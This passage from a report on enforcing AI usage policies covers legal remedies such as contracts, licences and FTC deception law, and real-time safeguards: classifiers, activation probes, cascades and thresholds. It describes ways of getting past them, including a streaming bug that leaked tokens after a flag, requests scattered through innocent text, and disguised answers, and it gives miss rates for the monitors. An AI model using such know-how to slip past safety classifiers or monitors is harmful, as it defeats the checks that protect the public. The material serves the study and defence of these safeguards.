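- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a contract claim by a website that published song lyrics. Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms, but it didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to enforce a right that belonged to copyright law.
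- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial judge in California rejected claims against a company that had collected public posts from X. He reasoned that X was using its standard terms to build a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted.

A ban on using outputs to train rival models is the most legally vulnerable of the usual rules, because it controls copying and reuse much as copyright does. Henderson and Lemley also think it could be challenged as a restraint on competition. They point out that the companies imposing it trained their own models on other people's text and defend that as fair use.

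Rules against impersonation or malware are more likely to survive preemption, because they address harm to people and a court could reasonably find that this makes them different in kind from copyright. Henderson and Lemley accept that narrow, specific rules of this sort might survive. The judge in *Bright Data* also made clear that he wasn't discussing negotiated contracts between two sophisticated parties, and many large business agreements are of that kind. Preemption is therefore a much smaller threat to the rules that protect the public than to those that protect providers from competitors, where the threat is serious.

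Their other objections apply to every rule. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a provider has no contract claim against somebody who finds a model's outputs online and misuses them. The provider may be able to sue the original user, but that user may have been free to share the outputs and may have little money. The provider would also struggle to calculate its loss from the use of text that it says it doesn't own.

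Laws against hacking don't make usage policies binding. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a computer system don't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a jailbreak counts as hacking, since the user only asks questions in a way that gets an answer. Other lawyers have argued that getting around a model's safeguards might sometimes count.

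The legal position is different when someone breaks into a system. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service and of selling others the means to generate harmful images. Microsoft relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and several other laws, and the court let it seize a website that the group used. Companies have generally not sued over misuse. This case is an important exception, but it fits Henderson and Lemley's analysis because the defendants allegedly had no right to access the system at all.

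AI companies have another reason not to sue over breaches of their terms. Many of them face lawsuits for collecting training data from websites, some of which now ban this in their own terms. If an AI company persuaded a court to enforce standard online terms, website owners might use the ruling against it.

### Training rival models on outputs

Disputes over *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs, come closest to testing these arguments. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of violating its terms of service. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

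These facts favour the provider more than the ones that worried Henderson and Lemley most. Their hypothetical competitor collects outputs that other people have posted and never enters into a contract. If Anthropic is right, the Chinese companies opened accounts, which meant accepting the terms. They also allegedly lied to get access. Henderson and Lemley expect claims over attempts to bypass a login system to be more successful, because courts have more experience with such claims.

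Even so, Anthropic didn't respond with a contract claim. Fortune (2026) reports that it called for coordinated action by industry, policymakers and the wider AI community, and argued that the conduct undermined US export controls. Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026) reports that OpenAI took a similar complaint about DeepSeek to Congress. Gizmodo, writing about a later accusation by Anthropic, notes that in both cases the company alleged a breach of its terms but nothing definitively illegal.

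The limited remedies help explain this. If the fraudulent accounts were under Anthropic's standard commercial terms, the contract would rule out damages for lost profits, which are probably the main loss when a competitor copies a model's abilities. The contract's liability cap would limit other damages to roughly what the accounts had already paid. A fraud claim might avoid some of the objections based on copyright, but the cap also covers claims outside contract law, as far as the law allows. An American court order would also be difficult to enforce against a company in China.

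Copyright and trade secret law have their own difficulties. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract the "real battleground", because copyright has long tolerated people who study how a system behaves without copying its code. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that the copying company can send many carefully designed questions and train its own model on the answers, without stealing the weights or breaking into a server. US trade secret law allows reverse engineering, and courts are divided on whether a contract can take that freedom away.

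A public authority might act where the provider does not. Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, said in 2025 that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. If the FTC adopted that view, it could use a breach of a company's rule as evidence in a public case. Henderson and Lemley would object, because they think rules against competition are bad policy whoever enforces them.

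### Models that anyone can download

Once somebody has downloaded a model's weights, the provider has no account to suspend. The licence may be the only limit left, and the provider can enforce it only by finding out about the misuse and going to court.

Licences differ greatly in what they prohibit. Meta publishes its Llama models under a restrictive licence with an acceptable use policy. The policy for Llama 3.2, from September 2024, bans a long list of harmful uses and forbids users from circumventing or removing safety measures. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the material for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Because the licence doesn't restrict how the model is used, using R1 for fraud would be illegal but wouldn't breach the licence.

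Restrictive licences have also loosened in places. The Llama 2 licence forbade people to use the model or its outputs to improve other large language models. With Llama 3.1, Meta dropped this ban and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model they built that way.

Some licences are meant to bind everyone who receives a model, including people who get it from someone other than the developer. The OpenRAIL family, which Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion helped to popularise, does this with a flow-down term: anyone who distributes the model or a modified version must impose the same use restrictions on the next person. This works only if each distributor keeps the terms attached, and Henderson and Lemley found that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. If copyright does not protect the weights, someone who downloads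 such a copy has neither infringed copyright nor agreed to the original restrictions.

Few cases of enforcement are documented. In March 2023, after the weights of the first Llama model spread online, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial sites that hosted copies. People began to contest the notices while the copies multiplied, and Meta eventually gave up.

Stable Diffusion's licence forbids harassing others or exploiting vulnerable groups, but people have widely used modified versions of the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley knew of no lawsuit by a model developer against any of these users. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites offering such images under California's law on unfair business practices, in a case that didn't depend on whether anyone had accepted a licence.

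Victims in a class action against Elon Musk's company xAI have added Stability AI as a defendant, according to their law firm, Lieff Cabraser. The complaint alleges that Stability AI trained its downloadable models on child sexual abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards, so that others could build "nudify" apps on them. A court has yet to decide whether a developer is liable for what others do with its weights. If the claim succeeds, it could give developers a much stronger reason to build in safeguards than a licence gives users to follow its terms.

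A restrictive licence still has some effect. Companies may follow it to avoid an expensive lawsuit, even one they would probably win. Henderson and Lemley's own evidence suggests that machine learning researchers take such terms seriously.

Legally binding terms may restrain the wrong people. For example, Meta's ban on circumventing safety measures has no exception for researchers who test a model's weaknesses in good faith, and criminals are likely to ignore it.

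### When the law holds the provider to its policy

A usage policy mostly lists what users must not do, but the provider may also make claims about its own conduct, either in the policy or in the pages around it. Those claims can create obligations that are enforceable without a user having to sue.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive. For years, it has applied the law to companies that broke promises in their own privacy policies.

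The same reasoning applies to promises about moderation. In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney accused NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, of falsely claiming that its AI filtered out cyberbullying. The company agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to under-18s.

How much the law against deceptive claims binds an AI provider depends on the wording of its policy. "You may not use the model for fraud" is a rule for users, and the provider doesn't deceive anyone merely because some users break it. "We monitor for fraud and ban offenders" is a factual claim, and it could be deceptive if the company had no such monitoring. Henderson and Lemley report that models readily gave medical, financial and legal advice that their providers' terms restricted. Stating a rule without a safeguard behind it would probably be deceptive only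 if the provider had led people to believe the safeguard existed. The law therefore gives companies a reason to describe their enforcement accurately, but also to say as little about it as possible.

Legislators can go further and dictate what a licence must contain. California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These providers must put a *latent disclosure*, a hidden mark that software can detect, in the images, video and audio that their systems generate. A provider that licenses its system to another company must "require by contract" that the licensee preserve the system's ability to include the mark. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The legislature later postponed the Act's start date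 to 2 August 2026.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much. They argue that if the licence is unenforceable, the requirement amounts to a best effort with very little incentive to comply. But the Act also places the duty to stop directly on the licensee, and it allows the state's Attorney General and local government lawyers to seek an injunction. A provider that breaks the Act faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. These provisions come close to Henderson and Lemley's recommendation that legislators decide which uses of AI to restrict.

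Their doubts are stronger for downloadable models. The 96 hours begin only when the provider knows about the change, and it has no routine way to find out what people do with their own copies. Revoking a licence doesn't delete the weights. Someone who got an unofficial copy of the model may also deny being a licensee, in which case neither the contract nor the duty to stop would clearly apply.

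## Blocking requests in real time

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can stop an answer before the user receives it, whereas legal remedies apply only after somebody has misused the model. To stop answers in time, the provider has to check every request and answer within moments, although nearly all are legitimate.

### The path of a request

When a user asks a model for ransomware, the provider's software can score the prompt before the model writes anything and block it if the score is above a set threshold. If the prompt passes, the model may still refuse it because of its training. A model can also be trained to refuse different requests depending on the user. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk.

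If the model begins to answer, the provider can check the output too. A language model writes one token at a time, and most apps display the text as it is written. Waiting for the complete answer would give the classifier more evidence, but the user would see an empty screen until the check finished. Classifiers therefore score the unfinished answer repeatedly, after every token or every few tokens, and the software cuts the answer off if a score crosses the threshold. A late alert is much less useful than an early one because the provider can't take back words that the user has already read.

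A bug in the code that connects the classifier to the model can also let harmful text through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that seemed to defeat Anthropic's classifiers completely. The output classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the flag. A provider can avoid this by holding back each token until the classifier has scored it, which adds a short delay.

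*Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running checks on live models, distinguishes *inline* checks, which can abort an answer, from *asynchronous* ones, which only observe it. An operator can set an inline check to *fail open*, so that the answer continues if the check doesn't return a score in time, or to *fail closed*, so that the answer stops. Failing open helps attackers whenever the system is overloaded, while failing closed means that a fault in the classifier causes an outage for everyone. A provider might reasonably set its checks for biological weapons to fail closed and its checks for spam to fail open.

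### Why a trained model still needs a classifier

Providers don't rely on trained refusals alone, because jailbreaks defeat them too often. Sharma and colleagues ran a programme of *red teaming*, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and then replayed a random tenth of the prompts against different configurations. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding a classifier on the input cut the success rate to 2%, and adding another on the output cut it to 0.5%.

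The starting figure is low, probably because many attackers had reworded their questions until they were nearly harmless. A separate test used only machine-generated attacks that had already succeeded against a model without safety training. Trained refusal alone let 86% of these through, and the classifiers reduced that to less than 5%.

Newer models refuse far more reliably. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks for hacking requests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that the model passes only if it withstands every one of an attacker's attempts. OpenAI runs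 its jailbreak tests without the production classifiers, which it says make harmful assistance much more difficult to obtain.

The disguises that get an attacker's request past a classifier also tend to make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The smaller drop worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

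A classifier is also easier to change than the model it protects. The provider can retrain the classifier to detect a new kind of misuse without changing how the model writes code or answers questions about history.

### Classifiers that read the text

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists several designs for these checks, including content filters, prompted language models, custom-trained classifiers and probes. The prompted models and the custom-trained classifiers both read the conversation as text.

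A prompted classifier is easier to update than a trained one but can be expensive to run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes a model that reasons through a written policy before classifying content, which takes extra computing power and time. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with three prompted versions of a larger model. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run.

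The researchers began with a *constitution*, a list of harmful and harmless categories in plain language. For chemical weapons, the harmful list included purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list included explaining high-school chemistry. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, combined them with known jailbreaks, and added ordinary conversations so the classifier would also learn what not to block.

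Researchers trained one classifier to judge the prompt and another to judge the answer as it is generated. After each token, the output classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. Early in training, the loss measured the error of each prediction separately. Later, the researchers gave increasing weight to the highest score so far, because in live use a single high score ends the answer.

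The first version was very hard to bypass. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app.

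The researchers then built a version that needed less computing power, with new thresholds and a longer list of harmless categories. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and it increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. These figures made the method look practical, but they come from a system that covered only chemical weapons and that the 183 attackers had never tried to break. When the researchers applied the improved method to the original, broader constitution, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

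Attackers later found ways to exploit the use of separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. They could scatter a harmful request through innocent material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt.

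An attack counted as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one. That is roughly half the rate, though two cases are too few to estimate it precisely. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because a larger model now read every answer.

### Probes

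A *probe* is a small classifier that avoids most of that computation by reusing work the model has already done. To produce each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, in each of its layers. These activations contain a lot of information about what the text means, and the probe uses them to estimate the probability of harm.

In the simplest kind, a *linear probe*, the calculation for each token is

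p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations, more than 20,000 times as many. Earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

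A probe that scores single tokens produces false alarms, because one odd word can raise the score. The 2026 system therefore averages scores over neighbouring tokens, 16 at a time in training. Another problem was that each training label applied to a whole conversation. If two conversations shared an innocent opening and only one turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that opening. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens the probe already scored highest, so that it could keep its score low until something harmful appeared. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the finished probe caught almost as many attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

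Probes can also miss harmful requests in long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google to detect requests for help with hacking. They tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, most of them harmless computer code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks, because a few harmful sentences hardly moved the average. The design they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3%. Training a probe directly on long prompts was another option, but it took 22 times the resources in their experiments.

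The selected probe was much weaker against disguised requests. It missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues tested only probes that read the prompt, so an output check might catch some of the missed attacks. Google has since used its probes in public versions of Gemini, and OpenAI added activation-based classifiers with GPT-5.6.

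Only an organisation that runs the model can use a probe, since nobody else has the activations. A probe trained on one model's activations generally won't work on another's, so each new model needs its own. The probe also has to fit into software that processes many users' requests in one batch and rearranges the batch at every step. *Undercurrent* keeps track of which activations belong to which request. An error in this tracking could lead a provider to block the wrong user.

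### Reflection AI's test on long sessions

An agent may run dozens of commands in one session, and a harmful step may come late. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., November 2026) describes a probe that the developer Reflection AI built for such sessions. The probe reads the activations of the company's Beam model and carries a memory of the session from token to token. It has only about 350,000 parameters of its own.

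The researchers divided recorded sessions, or *traces*, into *chunks*, each containing one request, action or explanation. An automated judge labelled each chunk harmful or harmless based on a language model's answers to a series of questions about it. The test set had 6,282 traces. The researchers compared the probe with text monitors, including one that used the model Kimi K3, and set each threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless traces in a separate validation set.

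The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and the Kimi K3 monitor caught 72.7%. But the two were not equally strict with individual chunks:

| Measure, at the 5% setting | Probe | Kimi K3 text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful traces caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged, from a separate collection | 0.56% | 0.03% |

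The probe and Kimi K3 are nearly equal at detecting whether a session contains misuse, but the probe is better at finding where the misuse occurs, which a system needs to know to interrupt it. Under a stricter limit that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless traces, the probe caught 65.0% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 27.7%, although Kimi K3's whole-number scores prevented it from using its full allowance of false alarms.

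The comparison probably favours the probe somewhat. The probe was trained on about a million chunks labelled by the same kind of judge that labelled the test set, while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model with a prompt and one attempt per chunk. On isolated requests, the text monitors did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

The probe's timing was less impressive than its accuracy. In 1,865 of 2,828 harmful traces, it raised its first alert before or during the first harmful chunk. It raised the alert later in 795 traces and never in 168. In the traces with late alerts, the user might already have received something useful.

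Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated red-teaming agent had made on Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But at least one successful attack remained unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe.

One test measured the delay caused by releasing each token only after a probe had scored it. When the probe shared the model's four processors, with 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but the operator had to pay for that processor.

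### When violations are rare

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate requests if violations are rare enough. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 10 million requests, 100 of them prohibited. Its classifier catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It therefore blocks 95 prohibited requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct.

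The result gets worse quickly as the rate of false positives rises:

| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9%, or 1 in 54 |
| 0.38% | 95 | 38,000 | 0.25%, or 1 in 401 |
| 5% | 95 | 500,000 | 0.02%, or 1 in about 5,300 |

In general, if a fraction π of requests is prohibited, and the classifier catches a fraction r of those and wrongly blocks a fraction f of the others, the share of blocks that are correct is

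πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, the false positive rate f affects the share of correct blocks far more than the catch rate r does. In the example, raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would stop five more harmful requests but leave the share of correct blocks at about 2%. To make half the blocks correct, the provider would have to cut false positives to about one in 105,000 legitimate requests.

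The figure of one prohibited request in 100,000 is invented but plausible. Anthropic estimates that about 0.002% of US conversations on its consumer app, or two in 100,000, break its election rules.

### Cascades

In a *cascade*, a check that uses little compute runs on all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate check that uses more. Many false positives are acceptable in the first check because it doesn't refuse the flagged requests itself.

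Suppose the first check in the example is the one that wrongly flags 5% of legitimate requests. It sends 95 harmful requests and about 500,000 legitimate ones to the second check, which catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. Together, the two checks block about 90 harmful requests and 5,000 legitimate ones. Compared with using the first check alone, the provider misses about five more harmful requests but wrongly blocks about 495,000 fewer legitimate ones, and it runs the expensive second check on only about 5% of the traffic.

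This works only if the second check can separate harmful from legitimate requests where the first could not. The legitimate requests that reach it look unusually suspicious, so a classifier that is wrong about 1% of ordinary traffic may be wrong about a much larger share of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that two text classifiers tended to rank attacks more similarly than a probe and a text classifier did. Combining a probe with a text classifier therefore stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers.

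The final system runs a probe on every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. It ran in the background on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. Of that traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

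Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with its predecessors:

| System | Computing cost, with the older pair of classifiers as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
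| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% figure is relative to the compute used by the older classifiers, not by the model itself. If the older pair increased total compute by about the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the new system would add less than 1%. This is a rough estimate because the two papers measured different models.

The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but in their own comparison the older design refused 0.073%. The cascade with a probe refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, and its main advantage is its lower computing cost.

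It held up well against attack. Red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. The comparison of vulnerability rates is again based on a few cases, and the researchers changed the test questions and the rewards partway through the series. However, experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers.

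In Google's cascade, Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. A request below the lower threshold goes through, one above the upper threshold counts as an attack, and one in between goes to a Gemini model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash about 8% of the time gave a lower estimated error than using either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, though the margins of error overlap. Because only uncertain requests go to Gemini, the probe's confident mistakes go uncorrected. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the probe alone can let a request through but can't block it.

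The first stage can check for a subject rather than for attacks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a fast filter that detects whether a conversation is about biology and, if so, sends it to a classifier that needs more compute. The subject of a conversation is probably harder to disguise than its purpose, but such a filter also forwards harmless conversations, such as biology students' homework questions.

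### Choosing the threshold

Moving a threshold down catches more misuse and blocks more legitimate work. In principle, a provider can find the right place for it by comparing what the two errors cost. Say a missed violation costs M, a wrongful block costs F, and the classifier gives a request a probability p of being a violation. Allowing the request has an expected cost of pM, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Blocking is cheaper when

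p > F / (F + M)

If missing a violation is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking a request, the provider should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being a violation. The threshold rises to 80% if a wrongful block is four times as bad as a miss. These thresholds assume that a score of 1% means a 1% chance. Classifier scores often aren't accurate probabilities, especially when attacks make up a much larger share of the training data than of real traffic, so developers usually set thresholds by counting errors on test data.

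Kramár and colleagues assigned explicit weights to three error rates: 50 for false positives on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Lowering the threshold to catch 10 more of every 100 attacks was therefore worthwhile only if it blocked less than 1 more of every 100 ordinary requests. They set the threshold using data that did not include the security questions, so the third weight affected only how they ranked the finished classifiers.

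Because these weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, a missed attack counts for far more than a wrongful block, even though ordinary false positives have the larger weight. With one attack in 100,000 requests, as in the illustrative example, a tenfold weight on ordinary false positives makes one missed attack count as much as about 10,000 wrongful blocks.

Other developers set a limit on false positives and then catch as much as they can within it. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers. They kept the pair that stopped the most jailbreaks while raising the false positive rate by no more than half a percentage point on a public collection of longer conversations. The limits on two other sets were looser.

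Alfano and colleagues applied their limit to whole sessions because one false alarm can interrupt hours of work. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a session of 200 steps would have an 18% chance of at least one. They also set different thresholds for user requests and model actions, since harmless requests and harmless actions have different ranges of scores.

A provider should set different blocking thresholds for different rules in its policy. A single detailed answer about a biological weapon could contribute to many deaths, and nobody can take it back once the user has it, so a low threshold makes sense even if it annoys thousands of people. The threshold for spam can be much higher, because missing one message does little harm and the provider may still notice the campaign later from the account's other activity.

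A low average false-positive rate can hide a heavy burden on one profession. In Google's tests, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of harmless security questions. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that false positives rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. If all 5,000 wrongful blocks in the illustrative example fell on 50,000 requests from security researchers, those researchers would have a tenth of their requests blocked while the provider reported a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

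Security is the hardest category to set a blocking threshold for, because wrongly blocking a request and wrongly allowing one both do harm. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block many security requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra. Before the launch, it said the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intends and might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. It plans to keep adjusting them.

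## After a block: refusal, a weaker model or verified access

When a classifier flags a request, the provider can refuse it, pass it to a less capable model, give partial help, or relax the block for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic has tried all four with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model.

### What the user gets

A refusal is the simplest response. When a classifier blocks a prompt that a developer's software has sent to one of Anthropic's recent models, the software gets an ordinary reply marked as a refusal, usually with a reason. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five reasons: cyber harm, biological harm, work on competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and a general category for other breaches of the usage policy. An attacker learns only that a classifier flagged the prompt,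 but a legitimate user has to reword the request or go elsewhere.

A *fallback* gives the user an answer from a less capable model. When the security classifier flags a request to Fable, Anthropic's apps run the same request on Claude Opus 4.8 and label the answer with that model's name. Flagged biology questions go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the classifier again because the flagged request is still in the conversation. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback.

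Falling back to a weaker model after a block is only as safe as that model. Anthropic relies on Opus 5 being less able than Fable to help someone trying to make weapons. Opus also has its own safeguards and may refuse the request. Each time a provider upgrades the fallback model, it has to check that the model's dangerous abilities are still far enough below those of the stronger model.

The average loss of usefulness can be modest. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the difference between their scores roughly measures this loss. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by agents. For the next pair of models, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research. But a professional penetration tester may lose access to the better model for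 most of the working day.

Users can also trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. An agent that opens a web page about malware may therefore switch to a weaker model in the middle of an unrelated task.

Developers who use the API have to request fallback themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn them to do so on every call, since features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can omit the setting. Developers can see from the API response which model answered, but they may not tell their users, so a student using a tutoring app built on Fable could get answers from Opus without knowing it.

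Partial help works best when the provider can separate useful output from dangerous output. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws, runs on a Mythos model. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that users receive only certain outputs, such as a description of the flaw or a patch, and that a person must approve each fix. The model rejects requests to carry out an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes plans to build Mythos into existing defensive tools as well. The separation is imperfect because a description of a flaw also helps an attacker who has obtained someone else's code.

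| Response | Safety | Usefulness | What the user can tell | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | High, if the classifier catches the request | None | That a block occurred, and usually why | The user's time, and sometimes the price of the blocked prompt |
| Fallback | Limited by what the weaker model can do | Good for ordinary questions, worse for difficult ones | Which model answered, if the app shows it | The weaker model's price, and sometimes the blocked prompt as well |
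| Partial answer | Depends on how cleanly the provider can separate the outputs | High for one narrow task | Everything or nothing, depending on the provider | The provider has to design a separate product or limit |
| Verified access | Depends on the checks and on later monitoring | High for those who qualify | The programme's published terms | Paperwork for the applicant and reviews for the provider |

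### Who pays for a blocked request

Providers usually charge API customers by the token, so they must decide whether to charge for prompts they decline to answer. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge for requests it blocked before the model had written anything. It now charges for these early blocks in three categories: biology, work on competing AI models, and extraction of reasoning. Early blocks for cybersecurity are still free but count towards the customer's request limit. If a classifier interrupts an answer, the customer pays for the prompt and the text already produced, whatever the category.

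Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. It wants to disrupt people who attack its safeguards on a large scale, and as of September 2026 it measured few false positives in the three categories.

The charge is unlikely to deter a well-funded attacker. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*. Sending 10,000 variations of a 2,000-token prompt would cost $200. That might discourage a hobbyist, but it is trivial for a state weapons programme or a company trying to copy a model.

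The figures on false positives can leave out blocks on legitimate work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) uses "false positive" to mean a block on content that the rule was not meant to cover. The rule covers dual-use biology, so if a virologist working on a vaccine asks a dual-use question and gets blocked, Anthropic can count the block as correct even though she did nothing wrong. If her prompt included 200,000 tokens of research papers, she would pay $2 for the blocked request and then pay again for the answer from Opus.

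Switching models also adds a caching expense. A provider keeps a processed copy of a conversation's beginning in a *cache*, so the model doesn't have to reprocess it for each new message. Each model has its own cache, and writing to a new one costs more than reading from an existing one. Switching a 200,000-token conversation to Opus 4.8 would cost at least $1.25 in cache charges. The credit described in Anthropic's *Fallback credit* cuts this to about 10 cents. Anthropic applies it automatically for customers who use its fallback tools, but developers who write their own retry code have to claim it within five minutes.

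### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided against a general release, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. On 9 June, it released Fable 5, the first publicly available model of that class. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners.

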